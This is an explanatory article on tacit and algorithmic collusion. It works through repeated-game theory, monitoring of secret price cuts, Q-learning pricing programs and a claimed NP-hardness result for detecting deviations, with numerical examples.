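# Algorithmic collusion and the difficulty of detecting price cuts

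## What keeps prices high when no contract can enforce them?

In tacit collusion, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or communicating. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, describe it as the ability of oligopolists, the few sellers in a concentrated market, to coordinate on higher prices or profits at consumers' expense without an explicit agreement. An open cartel can at least write its price down, which tacit colluders cannot do, but no court will enforce that price. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Any tacit colluder could win customers by charging slightly less than the others, so it is not obvious why the price stays up.

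Economists usually say that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. A seller that undercuts its rivals expects them to cut their prices in return, and may lose more from their cuts than it gained from its own. But rivals can only respond to a cut they notice. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argued that noticing a cut in a complex market is computationally infeasible unless P equals NP, which is an open question in computer science. If that is right, competition survives because of limits on computing power that artificial intelligence is removing.

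### An example market

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both choose their prices at the same moment, and each then sells

a − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

units. The number a is the strength of demand. It is 9 or 5 with equal chance, and neither seller observes it. Because a enters profit linearly, a seller who must choose a price in advance needs only its average, 7. (The hidden demand becomes important once a seller has to guess a rival's price from its own sales. Here sellers see prices directly.)

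A seller who charges p against a rival's price r expects a profit of (p − 1)(7 − p + 0.5r). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best reply, p = 4 + 0.25r. If the rival charges 7.5, the best reply is 5.875. The rival's best reply to that is about 5.47, the next is about 5.37, and the replies converge to 16/3, or about 5.33, which is the best reply to itself. This is the competitive, or Nash, price. When both sellers charge it, each expects a profit of about 18.78, and neither can gain in a single round by changing only its own price.

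If the sellers instead chose one common price to maximise their combined profit, each would earn (p − 1)(7 − 0.5p), which peaks at 21.125 when p = 7.5. This is the joint-profit or monopoly price. It is 41 per cent above the Nash price but raises each seller's profit by only 12.5 per cent. A seller facing a price of 7.5 earns more by charging 5.875, so the joint-profit price is not a best reply to itself. Departing from the cooperative price in this way is called a deviation.

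| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own expected profit | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 5.33 | 5.33 | 18.78 | 18.78 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | 7.5 | 7.5 | 21.13 | 21.13 |
| Best one-period cut | 5.875 | 7.5 | 23.77 | 15.84 |

The competitive price here is the Nash price of 5.33. It is well above the unit cost of 1 because the products differ, so each seller keeps some customers at a higher price. Any price above 5.33 is supra-competitive, whatever causes it.

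Maymin illustrates the argument with a market of the same form, where a is 10 or 4. However, Maymin's prices do not follow from the demand curve. For the strong state, Maymin gives a competitive price of about 5, but the best-reply calculation gives 7.33. The figures in the table replace that example.

### Trigger strategies and the discount factor

In a single round, then, 7.5 cannot last. Suppose instead that the sellers compete in every period with no known end, and that each sees the other's price once the period is over. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. It reflects the interest rate and the chance that the market will still exist. A profit of x in every period from now on is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

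The simplest plan that makes cutting costly is the grim trigger: charge 7.5 as long as both sellers have always charged 7.5, and after any other price charge 5.33 for ever. A seller who keeps to the plan earns 21.125/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who makes the best cut earns 23.77 once and 18.78 in every later period, which comes to 23.77 + 18.78 × δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, keeping to the plan is at least as good when

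21.125 ≥ (1 − δ) × 23.77 + δ × 18.78,

that is, when

δ ≥ (23.77 − 21.13)/(23.77 − 18.78) ≈ 0.53.

The exact threshold is 9/17. Maymin uses the same expression, with a general punishment profit where this one has the Nash profit.

A seller would also carry out the threat. Once the rival has switched to 5.33, charging 5.33 is the best reply, so the seller can't earn more by withholding the punishment. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame-perfect when no player would gain by abandoning it, whatever has happened so far.

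Sellers need very little patience to meet a threshold of 0.53, which corresponds to an interest rate of 89 per cent per period. A seller who changes prices every day or every week discounts the next period at a tiny fraction of that rate. If δ is only 0.3, the grim trigger cannot support a price of 7.5, but it can still support any common price from 5.33 up to about 6.53. This is because lowering the agreed price reduces the gain from cutting faster than it reduces the benefit of cooperating.

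Punishment can deter price cuts in this market without being permanent. A firm gains at most 2.64 from a cut and loses 2.35 in each period at the Nash price, so one period of punishment is too short for any δ below 1. Two periods, followed by a return to 7.5, are enough if δ is at least about 0.67.

The longer the rival takes to notice a price cut, the higher δ must be to deter it. If the rival notices only after k periods, the cheater earns 23.77 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 9/17. For k = 10, δ must be at least 0.94. If the rival never notices, no value of δ is high enough to deter the cut.

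High prices also depend partly on the sellers not knowing which period is the last. If both knew, each would charge 5.33 in that period, because no punishment could follow. The threat of punishment would then be empty in the period before as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

### The folk theorem

The example market illustrates a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Friedman (1971) proved the version closest to the grim trigger in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for an infinitely repeated game). Suppose an outcome gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the single round does. If the players discount the future little enough, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces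 that outcome on average. The players sustain it by threatening to return permanently to the one-round equilibrium if anyone deviates.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, considerably widened the set of possible equilibrium outcomes. They proved that with two players, any feasible pair of average payoffs above the minimax levels can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the example market, if prices cannot go below zero, the harshest thing a rival can do is give its product away. The seller's best reply is a price of 4, so its minimax payoff is 9. The equilibrium outcomes include the joint-profit outcome and some that leave both sellers worse off than competition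 would.

The hard part of the proof is getting players to punish. A seller who gives its product away while the rival charges 4 sells nine units at a loss of 1 each. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, point out that the basic folk theorem, which requires only Nash equilibrium, relies on threats like this that a player might well not carry out. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by having both minimax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the cooperative outcome. If either stops early, the punishment restarts. With three or more players, such mutual punishment may be impossible, so the players who punish receive a small permanent reward afterwards. This requires payoffs that can vary separately for different players, a condition Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. They show that the theorem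 fails in a three-player game that violates this condition because all three players always receive the same payoff.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that sellers don't need a different punishment for every possible sequence of past offences. Any outcome path that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation) can support is also the outcome of a "simple" one. A simple strategy profile consists of one path to follow at the start and one punishment path for each player, so two sellers need three paths in all. Each player's punishment is the same whatever the offence, and it restarts if that player deviates from it. Abreu calls a collection of such punishments a simple penal code. An optimal code holds each deviator to the worst equilibrium that player could face.

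In the example market, a short price war deters cheating more effectively than the grim trigger. Suppose both sellers respond to any deviation by charging 3.17 for one period and then returning to 7.5. If either refuses to charge 3.17, they repeat the war period. During the war each earns 11.74, which is 9.39 less than in a normal period. A seller can gain at most 2.64 in one period, either by cheating on the high price or by refusing to fight. Neither deviation is profitable if 9.39δ is at least 2.64, so the joint-profit price holds for any δ above about 0.28, compared with 0.53 for the grim trigger. Sellers need to know only whether a cut took place, not how large it was or, in this symmetric version, who made it.

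Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raised a doubt about all such schemes. If a punishment also hurts the punisher, both sides would like to call it off, and they may do so if they can renegotiate after a deviation. A seller who expects this has less to fear from cheating. Farrell and Maskin found that in many games this prospect strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. The objection is strongest where sellers can talk. Tacit colluders by definition do not, although one of them could still offer to end the punishment by raising its price.

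All of these constructions assume that players see what the others did, which economists call perfect monitoring. Halpern and colleagues state explicitly that after each round the players observe exactly which actions the others took. Fudenberg and Maskin relax one part of the assumption, since their players need not see the probabilities with which a rival randomises, but they still see the resulting action. Perfect monitoring is a reasonable description of two petrol stations facing each other across a road, but a poor one of suppliers who grant private discounts, because each supplier has only noisy evidence of what the others charge.

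The theorem also leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach. Charging 5.33 in every period, regardless of what happened before, is an equilibrium of the example market for every value of δ. For a patient pair, 6, 7 and 7.5 can also be equilibrium prices. The open textbook section *16.6 Supergames* makes the same criticism of the theorem and adds that the grim trigger generally depends on everyone knowing the structure of the game and the others' preferences. Two sellers who never speak would have to arrive at the same high price and the same understanding of what follows a cut. A proof that suitable strategies exist does not show how to find one, or how much computation the search would take.

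### P, NP and NP-hardness

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the input size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of a hundred yes-or-no choices would need about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second.

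P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one that works may not be. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) calls 3-SAT the prototype from which computer scientists derive the other NP-hard problems. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, they show how to rewrite any 3-SAT list as an instance of it.

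Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives two reasons, though neither is a proof. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed. The second is that a single success would put every problem in NP into P. The question was still open in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). A few days earlier, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had found algorithms that refute a stronger belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The running time of these algorithms still grows faster than any polynomial, so they don't settle whether P equals NP.

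Statements of this kind describe growth as n increases without limit, and may imply nothing about inputs of realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but the inputs people care about may all be easy. Fortnow and Gasarch even ask in *Another Step Towards Optiland* what P = NP would let anyone do today, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot. A proof that detecting price cuts is NP-hard would therefore not show that sellers in an actual market find it hard.

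### Q-learning

Sellers in the folk theorem know the demand curve and reason about each other's plans, but the pricing programs in much of the experimental work on collusion do neither. Many use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of taking that action in that state. In a pricing game, the state is commonly the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period, and the action is the price to charge now. With fifteen possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

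In each period the program usually picks the price with the highest entry in the current row. Now and then it picks one at random, so as to keep exploring. It then receives a profit π, finds itself in a new state s′, and revises the one cell it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest entry in row s′].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The term in brackets is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the program's new position.

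In the example market with δ = 0.9, charging 7.5 forever against a rival that does the same is worth 21.125/0.1 = 211.25. If the program cuts its price to 5.875, it earns 23.77 in that period and moves to the row "I charged 5.875, the rival charged 7.5". If the program has learned from earlier price wars that only Nash profits follow, the best entry in that row is about 187.8 and the bracketed term in the rule is 192.8, so cutting appears worse than holding at 7.5. If the rival has usually not responded to cuts, so that the best entry is still 211.25, the bracketed term is 213.9 and cutting appears better.

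The learning rule has no step for detecting or punishing cheating. A rival's reaction to a price cut affects what the program learns only through the value of the table row that follows the cut. Two such tables can together produce the same behavior as a trigger strategy, although neither program contains one. Prices can also stay high simply because neither program has yet tried the cut often enough to learn that it is profitable.

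## How well must firms observe each other for high prices to hold?

A seller using a trigger strategy must detect a rival's price cut before it can respond, but many sellers never see what a rival actually charges. Monitoring is imperfect but public when all sellers see the same noisy signal, such as a market price, and private when each sees only its own, such as its own sales. In both cases a seller has to infer a cut from evidence that could also be due to chance.

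### Secret price cuts

The economic analysis of this problem goes back to Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Stigler assumed that sellers would like to share a monopoly's profit and asked what prevents them. Sellers have to enforce a price that they mostly cannot see, but they can see where customers go. A secret discount benefits the seller who grants it only if it attracts extra business, so profitable cheating shows up in other sellers' orders.

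Customers also come and go for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares a seller trying to detect price cuts to a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20. That could easily be chance. Losing 40 in 100 is more suspicious, and chance can't plausibly explain losing 400 in 1,000, although the player loses the same share of rounds each time. The three results are about 1.5, 2.2 and 6.9 standard deviations above what a fair die would give, because luck averages out over many rounds while the effect of cheating persists.

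Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take before a rival became suspicious. With ten sellers and 100 regular buyers, each of whom stays with the same seller 90 per cent of the time, a price-cutter can raise its sales by 5.4 per cent at the expense of any one rival without making that rival suspicious. Taking as much from all nine rivals raises its sales by about 50 per cent. If the nine compare records, the limit falls below 30 per cent. The percentage gain possible without detection is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of buyers, so four times as many buyers would halve it.

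Stigler used this to predict where collusion would work. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a discount to a single small customer. If 100 customers get the same discount, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and if 1,000 do, discovery is almost certain. He therefore expected secret discounts to go to large buyers. He also expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, and worst in trades such as construction, where the important buyers keep changing. Sellers who detect cuts slowly can still collude, but only at a price not far above the competitive one, where undercutting adds little profit.

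### A hidden cut in the example market

Suppose the two sellers in the example market no longer see each other's prices. The strength of demand, a, is the same for both and is redrawn each period as either 9 or 5. Each seller's sales also include an independent random term with a standard deviation of 1. When both charge the joint-profit price of 7.5, each sells 3.25 units on average. If one secretly cuts its price to 5.875, its average sales rise to 4.88 units and the other's fall to 2.44.

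The victim is looking for a drop of 0.81 units in a series whose standard deviation is 2.24, most of which comes from a. Suppose it averages its sales over n periods and concludes that the rival has cheated if the average is too low. It wants a false alarm in only 5 per cent of such reviews and a 90 per cent chance of catching a real cut. The standard formula for a one-sided test gives

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × standard deviation / shift in the mean)².

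| What the victim can see | Average if both comply | Average after the cut | Standard deviation | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sales | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.24 | 65 |
| The rival's sales minus its own | 0 | 2.44 | 1.41 | 3 |
| The rival's price | 7.5 | 5.875 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the two firms' sales works much better because *a* affects both equally and so cancels out of the difference. The price cut also moves their sales in opposite directions, so the difference shifts three times as much.

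All three tests need only simple arithmetic: the victim adds up some numbers, divides, and compares the result with a threshold. The first test, which uses the plain average, needs 65 periods, but the victim can improve on it. Because a has only two values, sales cluster around two levels, and a test that uses this fact needs about 18 periods. It compares how probable the whole sales record is with and without the cut. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more cheats, so only better data, not more computing power, would shorten the wait further.

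How long 65 periods lasts depends on how often the sellers set prices. A cut that goes unnoticed for k periods is unprofitable only if δᵏ is at least 9/17, so the sellers need a δ of at least 0.81 when k = 3 and 0.990 when k = 65. A seller who changes prices daily has a δ well above 0.990. For a seller who renegotiates contracts every quarter, 65 periods is 16 years, and a quarterly δ of 0.990 corresponds to an interest rate of about 4 per cent a year, so collusion is at best borderline. This calculation ignores false alarms, which are the main problem caused by imperfect monitoring.

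### Price wars that nobody caused

Stigler explained how sellers might notice cheating but did not work out an equilibrium in which they respond to it. Edward Green and Robert Porter worked one out in 1984, for firms that choose quantities in secret. In their model, everyone sees the market price, which depends on total output and a random demand shock.

1. Each firm produces less than it would under competition, which keeps the price high on average.
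2. As long as the market price stays above a fixed threshold, the firms continue.
3. If the price falls below the threshold, for whatever reason, they all produce the competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods.
4. They then return to the low quantity and start again.

A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the threshold and start a price war. If the threshold and the length of the war are set correctly, the added risk outweighs the gain, and no firm cheats. Every firm can then work out that a low price must be the result of weak demand, but they fight the price war anyway, because without it cheating would be safe. Awaya and Krishna (2020) note in *Information exchange in cartels* that competition law lets firms exchange aggregate figures on the reasoning that collusion is difficult when nobody can identify the price-cutter.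 In Green and Porter's model, firms can collude without identifying anyone because the price war punishes them all, but they lose profits in the wars that weak demand sets off.

Suppose both sellers in the example market see a trade index that is weak in 10 per cent of periods when both charge 7.5, and in 30 per cent when either one cuts its price. They respond to a weak index with a price war, in which both charge the Nash price for a while. With δ = 0.95, the war has to last 23 periods to deter a cut. A false alarm comes after ten periods of collusion on average, so two sellers who never cheat spend about 23 of every 33 periods in a price war. These false alarms reduce their average discounted profit to 19.79, compared with 21.13 under undisturbed collusion and 18.78 under competition.

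Greater patience barely raises profits. With δ = 0.99, a war of 14 periods is enough to deter cheating, but the average profit is still only 19.80. A price cut gains the cheating seller 2.64 and raises the risk of war by 20 percentage points, so a war must cost at least 13.2 to deter it. An honest seller faces a 10 per cent risk of the same war in every collusive period, so it loses at least 1.32 per period on average. No choice of war length avoids this loss, because it depends on how much more often the index is weak after a cut. If some signals were far more likely after cheating than after compliance, the sellers could reserve wars for those signals and lose less.

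*Collusion with secret price cuts* reports laboratory experiments in which people colluded less under imperfect information than under perfect information, as theory predicts. Under imperfect information, they seemed to settle on the one-round Nash outcome, although theory allows them to do better by using trigger strategies with occasional price wars.

### Telling one cheat from another

Price wars reduce every seller's profit. If the evidence showed which seller had probably cut its price, the others could punish that seller by taking some of its future business, which would leave total profit unchanged. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which this is possible and the folk theorem holds despite imperfect public monitoring.

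The conditions concern how a deviation changes the probabilities of the public signals. Individual full rank means that each of a player's actions produces a distribution of signals that the player cannot reproduce by mixing other actions. Pairwise identifiability, the central requirement in Fudenberg and colleagues' account, means that no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by another.

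In the example market, publishing each firm's sales would satisfy the second condition for simple price cuts, since a cut by seller 1 raises seller 1's sales and lowers seller 2's, and a cut by seller 2 does the opposite. Publishing only total sales would not satisfy it, because the total depends on the sum of the two prices, and a cut of a given size therefore has the same effect on the total whichever seller makes it.

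According to the summary *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), one action profile with both properties is enough to support outcomes that improve on a one-round Nash equilibrium. Almost all games have such a profile if there are at least as many public outcomes as the two players have actions combined. Two sellers with fifteen possible prices each would need 30 distinguishable outcomes to meet this condition. Supporting payoffs down to the minimax level requires more, and it is enough that every profile of pure actions has individual full rank. The trade index, with only two values, is too coarse to meet these conditions. Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin had already shown in 1986 that partners who see only success or failure fall short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient they are.

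Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin hold the quality of the signal fixed and let the discount factor δ approach 1. In that limit, a very noisy signal works as well as a clear one because the players are patient enough to wait for the evidence. Actual sellers face a particular interest rate and amount of noise, and the theorem does not establish whether high prices can hold under that combination.

### A bound that combines patience and evidence

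An answer came from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. They proved that in any Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy monitoring, for every player and every possible deviation,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is what the player would earn from the deviation in one round. The payoff variance measures how much the player's profit per round varies as the sellers change what they do in equilibrium. Economists average all three quantities over the game, giving later rounds less weight.

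Detectability measures how far the deviation shifts the distribution of signals. If a signal y has probability p(y) when everyone complies and q(y) when the player deviates, detectability is the χ²-divergence

χ² = sum over all y of (p(y) − q(y))² / p(y).

For the trade index, χ² is 0.2²/0.1 + 0.2²/0.9, or about 0.44. If the index were weak in 50 per cent of periods under compliance and 70 per cent after a cut, the shift would still be 20 points, but χ² would be only 0.16. For the same shift, a signal is better evidence of cheating when it is rare when firms comply.

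The χ²-divergence appears in the bound because it affects how much future profits must vary to deter cheating. A seller who cheats today must expect lower profits later, so later profits have to depend on today's signal, and the dependence has to be strong if cheating hardly changes the signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculated that the minimum variance in future profits needed to deter a deviation is proportional to the square of the gain from deviating and inversely proportional to the χ²-divergence. Future profits can vary only if the sellers' behavior varies, and discounting limits how much variation can still matter after today. Adding up these requirements period by period gives the bound.

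The bound explains why Green and Porter's firms had to fight price wars. If two sellers charged 7.5 in every period, their payoff variance would be zero, and by the formula they could not deter any profitable price cut. With noisy monitoring, payoffs must therefore vary over time even when everyone complies. They can stay constant under perfect monitoring because a visible price cut has infinite detectability.

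In the example market, suppose the sellers charge 7.5 in some periods and the Nash price in the rest, and the only evidence about one seller's price is the other's sales. The cut to 5.875 then has a detectability of about 0.61. With δ = 0.95, the bound requires the sellers to spend at least 11 per cent of the time, in discounted terms, at the Nash price. If the difference between their sales is public, detectability rises to 18.5 and the minimum falls below 0.4 per cent. Harsher price wars could be shorter. A given scheme may spend much more time in price wars than the minimum. With the trade index, the minimum is 15 per cent, but the scheme with 23-period wars spends 57 per cent.

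The scope for cooperation depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. If the ratio is very small, no equilibrium does much better than players acting in their own interest one round at a time. This holds however fast the players can compute, whether signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and tells each player what to do. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse, that players can reach almost any payoffs that improve on Nash equilibrium if the ratio is large, monitoring is public, each player's action has its own independent signal, and no signal is too rare. If evidence is a hundred times weaker, the discount rate must therefore be roughly a hundred times lower to compensate.

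Larger groups need more information about each other's actions to sustain cooperation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) models N players with discount factor δ, whose actions contain some noise and who receive a public signal carrying a limited amount of information, K, about what they all did. If (1 − δ) × N/K grows without limit, cooperation collapses. If (1 − δ) × N × log N/K shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds, and the players can sustain cooperation with random audits that reveal the actions of a few of them each period. Doubling the number of sellers therefore requires about twice the information or half the discount rate. Punishing everyone together after a bad total is far less effective, because it works only if 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with N. This makes Green–Porter price wars hopeless in a large market.

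### Sales reports that nobody can check

The victim of the price cut in the example market needed 65 periods to detect it from its own sales but only three with both firms' figures, so the sellers have an obvious reason to exchange data. But the three-period test works only with audited figures, because a cheating seller can easily lie about its sales. A seller who has cut its price to 5.875 can subtract 2.44 from its true sales before reporting them. Its reports then track the victim's sales exactly as they would if it had not cut its price, and both series look like those of a slightly weaker market.

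Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 that even unverifiable reports between firms can support nearly perfect collusion. Each firm in their model sees only its own sales, which are very noisy. A price cut hardly changes the distribution of any rival's sales, so without communication the firms can't deter cuts, and profits stay close to the competitive level. The result depends on the assumption that firms' sales are more closely correlated when their prices are similar than when their prices differ.

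After each period the firms announce their sales. If the announcements fit together, the firms keep charging the monopoly price, and if not, they start a price war. A firm that has complied can do little better than tell the truth, because its own sales are its best guide to what its rival will announce. If it has cut its price, it can no longer predict well what figure it needs to match, so mismatches become frequent. The seller in the example market could lie successfully only because changes in a move both firms' sales by the same amount whatever prices they charge.

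Reports can also reduce the profits firms lose to punishment. In the model in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2019), firms exchange unverifiable sales figures before reliable ones become public. After an unexpected swing in market share, they can shift share back towards the firm that lost it, so they resort to price wars less often. Spector found that this may yield profits that no ordinary symmetric collusive equilibrium could produce without communication. Because the firms communicate, neither model is one of tacit collusion, but both show how much profit sellers can lose by not communicating when they observe only their own sales.

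### When faster reactions and better information hurt

With perfect monitoring, quick reactions help firms collude, since a firm that cheats has less time to profit. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved that quick reactions can instead prevent collusion when monitoring is noisy. In their model, two firms sell identical goods and choose quantities, as in Green and Porter's model. News arrives continuously, without jumps, through a public signal that depends only on total supply. As the time between output adjustments shrinks, the highest profit that any collusive scheme can support falls to the competitive level.

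Frequent adjustment makes collusion harder to sustain because it produces more false alarms, in which a price war starts although no firm has cheated. Suppose that cheating for a full day shifts that day's signal by one standard deviation and earns a tenth of what a price war would cost the cheat. If the firms adjust once a day, they can deter cheating by setting the threshold for a price war about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a false alarm on 1.4 per cent of days. If they adjust 100 times a day, cheating in one interval earns a hundredth as much but shifts that interval's signal by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the best threshold produces a false alarm every three or four days. At 10,000 adjustments a day, there are more than two false alarms daily, and the price wars cost more than the collusion is worth.

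The firms would do better to collect a whole day's evidence before judging it, but this plan fails if they can still adjust output during the day, because each would watch the running total. After a good morning, a price war in the evening would be unlikely, so producing extra would carry little risk. After a bad morning, each would leave it to the other to cut output and improve the day's result. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that transferring profit between the firms does not solve the problem either. A signal of total supply does not show which firm cheated, so a transfer that deters one firm from overproducing tempts the other to do so.

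All of these conditions matter, and they are not met when sellers can see each other's individual sales or when bad news arrives in occasional lumps, such as the loss of a large contract. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce studied news of that kind in 1991 and found that some cooperation survives frequent moves. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to the lysine cartel, which failed while it relied on a target price and then switched to monthly output figures for each company. These figures were slower and more detailed, which removed two of the obstacles.

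For firms that do meet the conditions, a moderate interval between adjustments is best. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this prediction in the laboratory by varying how long players had to wait before changing output. Under imperfect monitoring, the ability to react quickly no longer helped players collude.

More information can also undermine collusion, because a seller may use it to work out when and where cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, distinguish this effect from two that favour collusion, since information also helps firms detect cheating and set the right collusive price. In their example, two sellers each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the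 monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever suits the weather, and competition between them reduces the profit.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model has several regional markets, each with a home firm that has the lowest costs there. The cartel earns the most when each firm sells only in its home market. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its market, and it needs no data from other markets to set its own price. Detailed information about rivals' prices and sales therefore doesn't help enforcement, but it does show firms which foreign market is currently worth entering. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that more precise information then raises the discount factor δ that the cartel needs. When entry is harder to notice, information also helps detection, and an intermediate level of transparency can be best for the cartel.

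This result depends on private information. If every signal is public and sellers base their prices only on public signals, a more precise signal never reduces what they can achieve, because they could always agree to act on a less precise version of it. But a seller who has learned something privately cannot credibly promise to ignore it. Sugaya and Wolitzky built an example with constant costs and demand in which visible prices prevent the firms from dividing the market, though their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. But they report that full transparency is best for colluding firms when differentiated products have linear demand curves and firms compete in prices, as in the market with two sellers and prices of 5.33 and 7.5.

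## Is spotting a price cut a computationally hard problem?

In the example market, the tests for a secret price cut need only simple arithmetic, and better data makes them quicker. Maymin argues that detection is much harder in a complex market. A seller whose sales fall has to work out whether some state of demand could explain it, and if demand depends on many hidden conditions, there may be too many states to check.

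### Planning, monitoring and enforcing

The model has N firms that each sell K products. In each period, the firms set their prices simultaneously. Sales depend on those prices, on a demand state that no firm observes, and on random noise. Everyone then sees all prices and sales. A short description of a market can allow for a very large number of demand states. If demand depends on thirty yes-or-no conditions, the conditions fit on a page but combine into more than a billion states.

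To collude, the firms must solve three problems, and Maymin offers a proof that each is NP-hard:

- The strategy problem is to find the prices that maximise joint profit.
- The Collusion Detection Problem is to decide whether the observed prices and sales are consistent with every firm having complied, in at least one demand state.
- The punishment problem is to choose which firms should price aggressively after a deviation, when each aggressive price costs the punisher a unit of profit. It contains minimum vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of picking the fewest points in a network so that every link has a picked point at one end or the other.

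A firm that competes only has to choose its best prices given its rivals' prices. According to Proposition 4, it can do so in polynomial time if demand is differentiable and costs are convex. Competing therefore takes much less computation than colluding in this model.

Computer scientists had already studied how to detect a cheat. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) examines whether players can work out logically who has departed from a plan. If the state of the game is hidden, no algorithm solves the problem in general, however long it runs. An algorithm does exist if only the players' actions are hidden from each other and the players start with finite uncertainty about the state. Maymin studies how fast an algorithm can be.

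### From 3-SAT to a sales record

Maymin proves that detecting a price cut is NP-hard by rewriting lists of 3-SAT conditions as markets. Each demand state corresponds to one assignment of true and false to the variables, and the sales figures show which conditions hold.

A small version has three hidden facts about the week: whether it is a holiday (x), whether the weather is hot (y), and whether a large customer is restocking (z). Together they give eight demand states. Each product sells one unit if its condition holds and none otherwise.

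| Product | Sells one unit if |
|---|---|
| A | x or y or z |
| B | x or not y or z |
| C | not x or y or z |
| D | not x or not y or z |

Suppose all four products sold. If the large customer was restocking, every condition holds, so at least one demand state explains the record. The answer to the detection problem is therefore yes, meaning that the record is consistent with compliance.

Suppose there are four more products with the same conditions, except that "not z" replaces "z". Each of the eight states then leaves exactly one product unsold. For example, in a hot holiday week when the customer is restocking, the product that needs "not x or not y or not z" doesn't sell. If the record shows that all eight sold, no state explains it, so the answer is no.

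A seller can check eight states by hand, but n facts give 2ⁿ states. When everything in the record sold, deciding whether any state explains it is exactly the 3-SAT problem. A fast algorithm for the detection problem would therefore imply that P = NP.

### The theorem and its extensions

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but Maymin needs detection to fail in the particular market the firms are in. He therefore assumes (Assumption 6) that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve that market's detection problem with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

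Theorem 5 covers both possible answers to the P versus NP question. If P = NP, the firms can find the joint-profit prices, check every record for compliance and compute the best punishment, all in polynomial time. They charge the joint-profit prices until a record fails the check, punish for a fixed number of periods, and then return to those prices. Maymin relies on Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's folk theorem to conclude that this strategy is an equilibrium when δ is close to 1.

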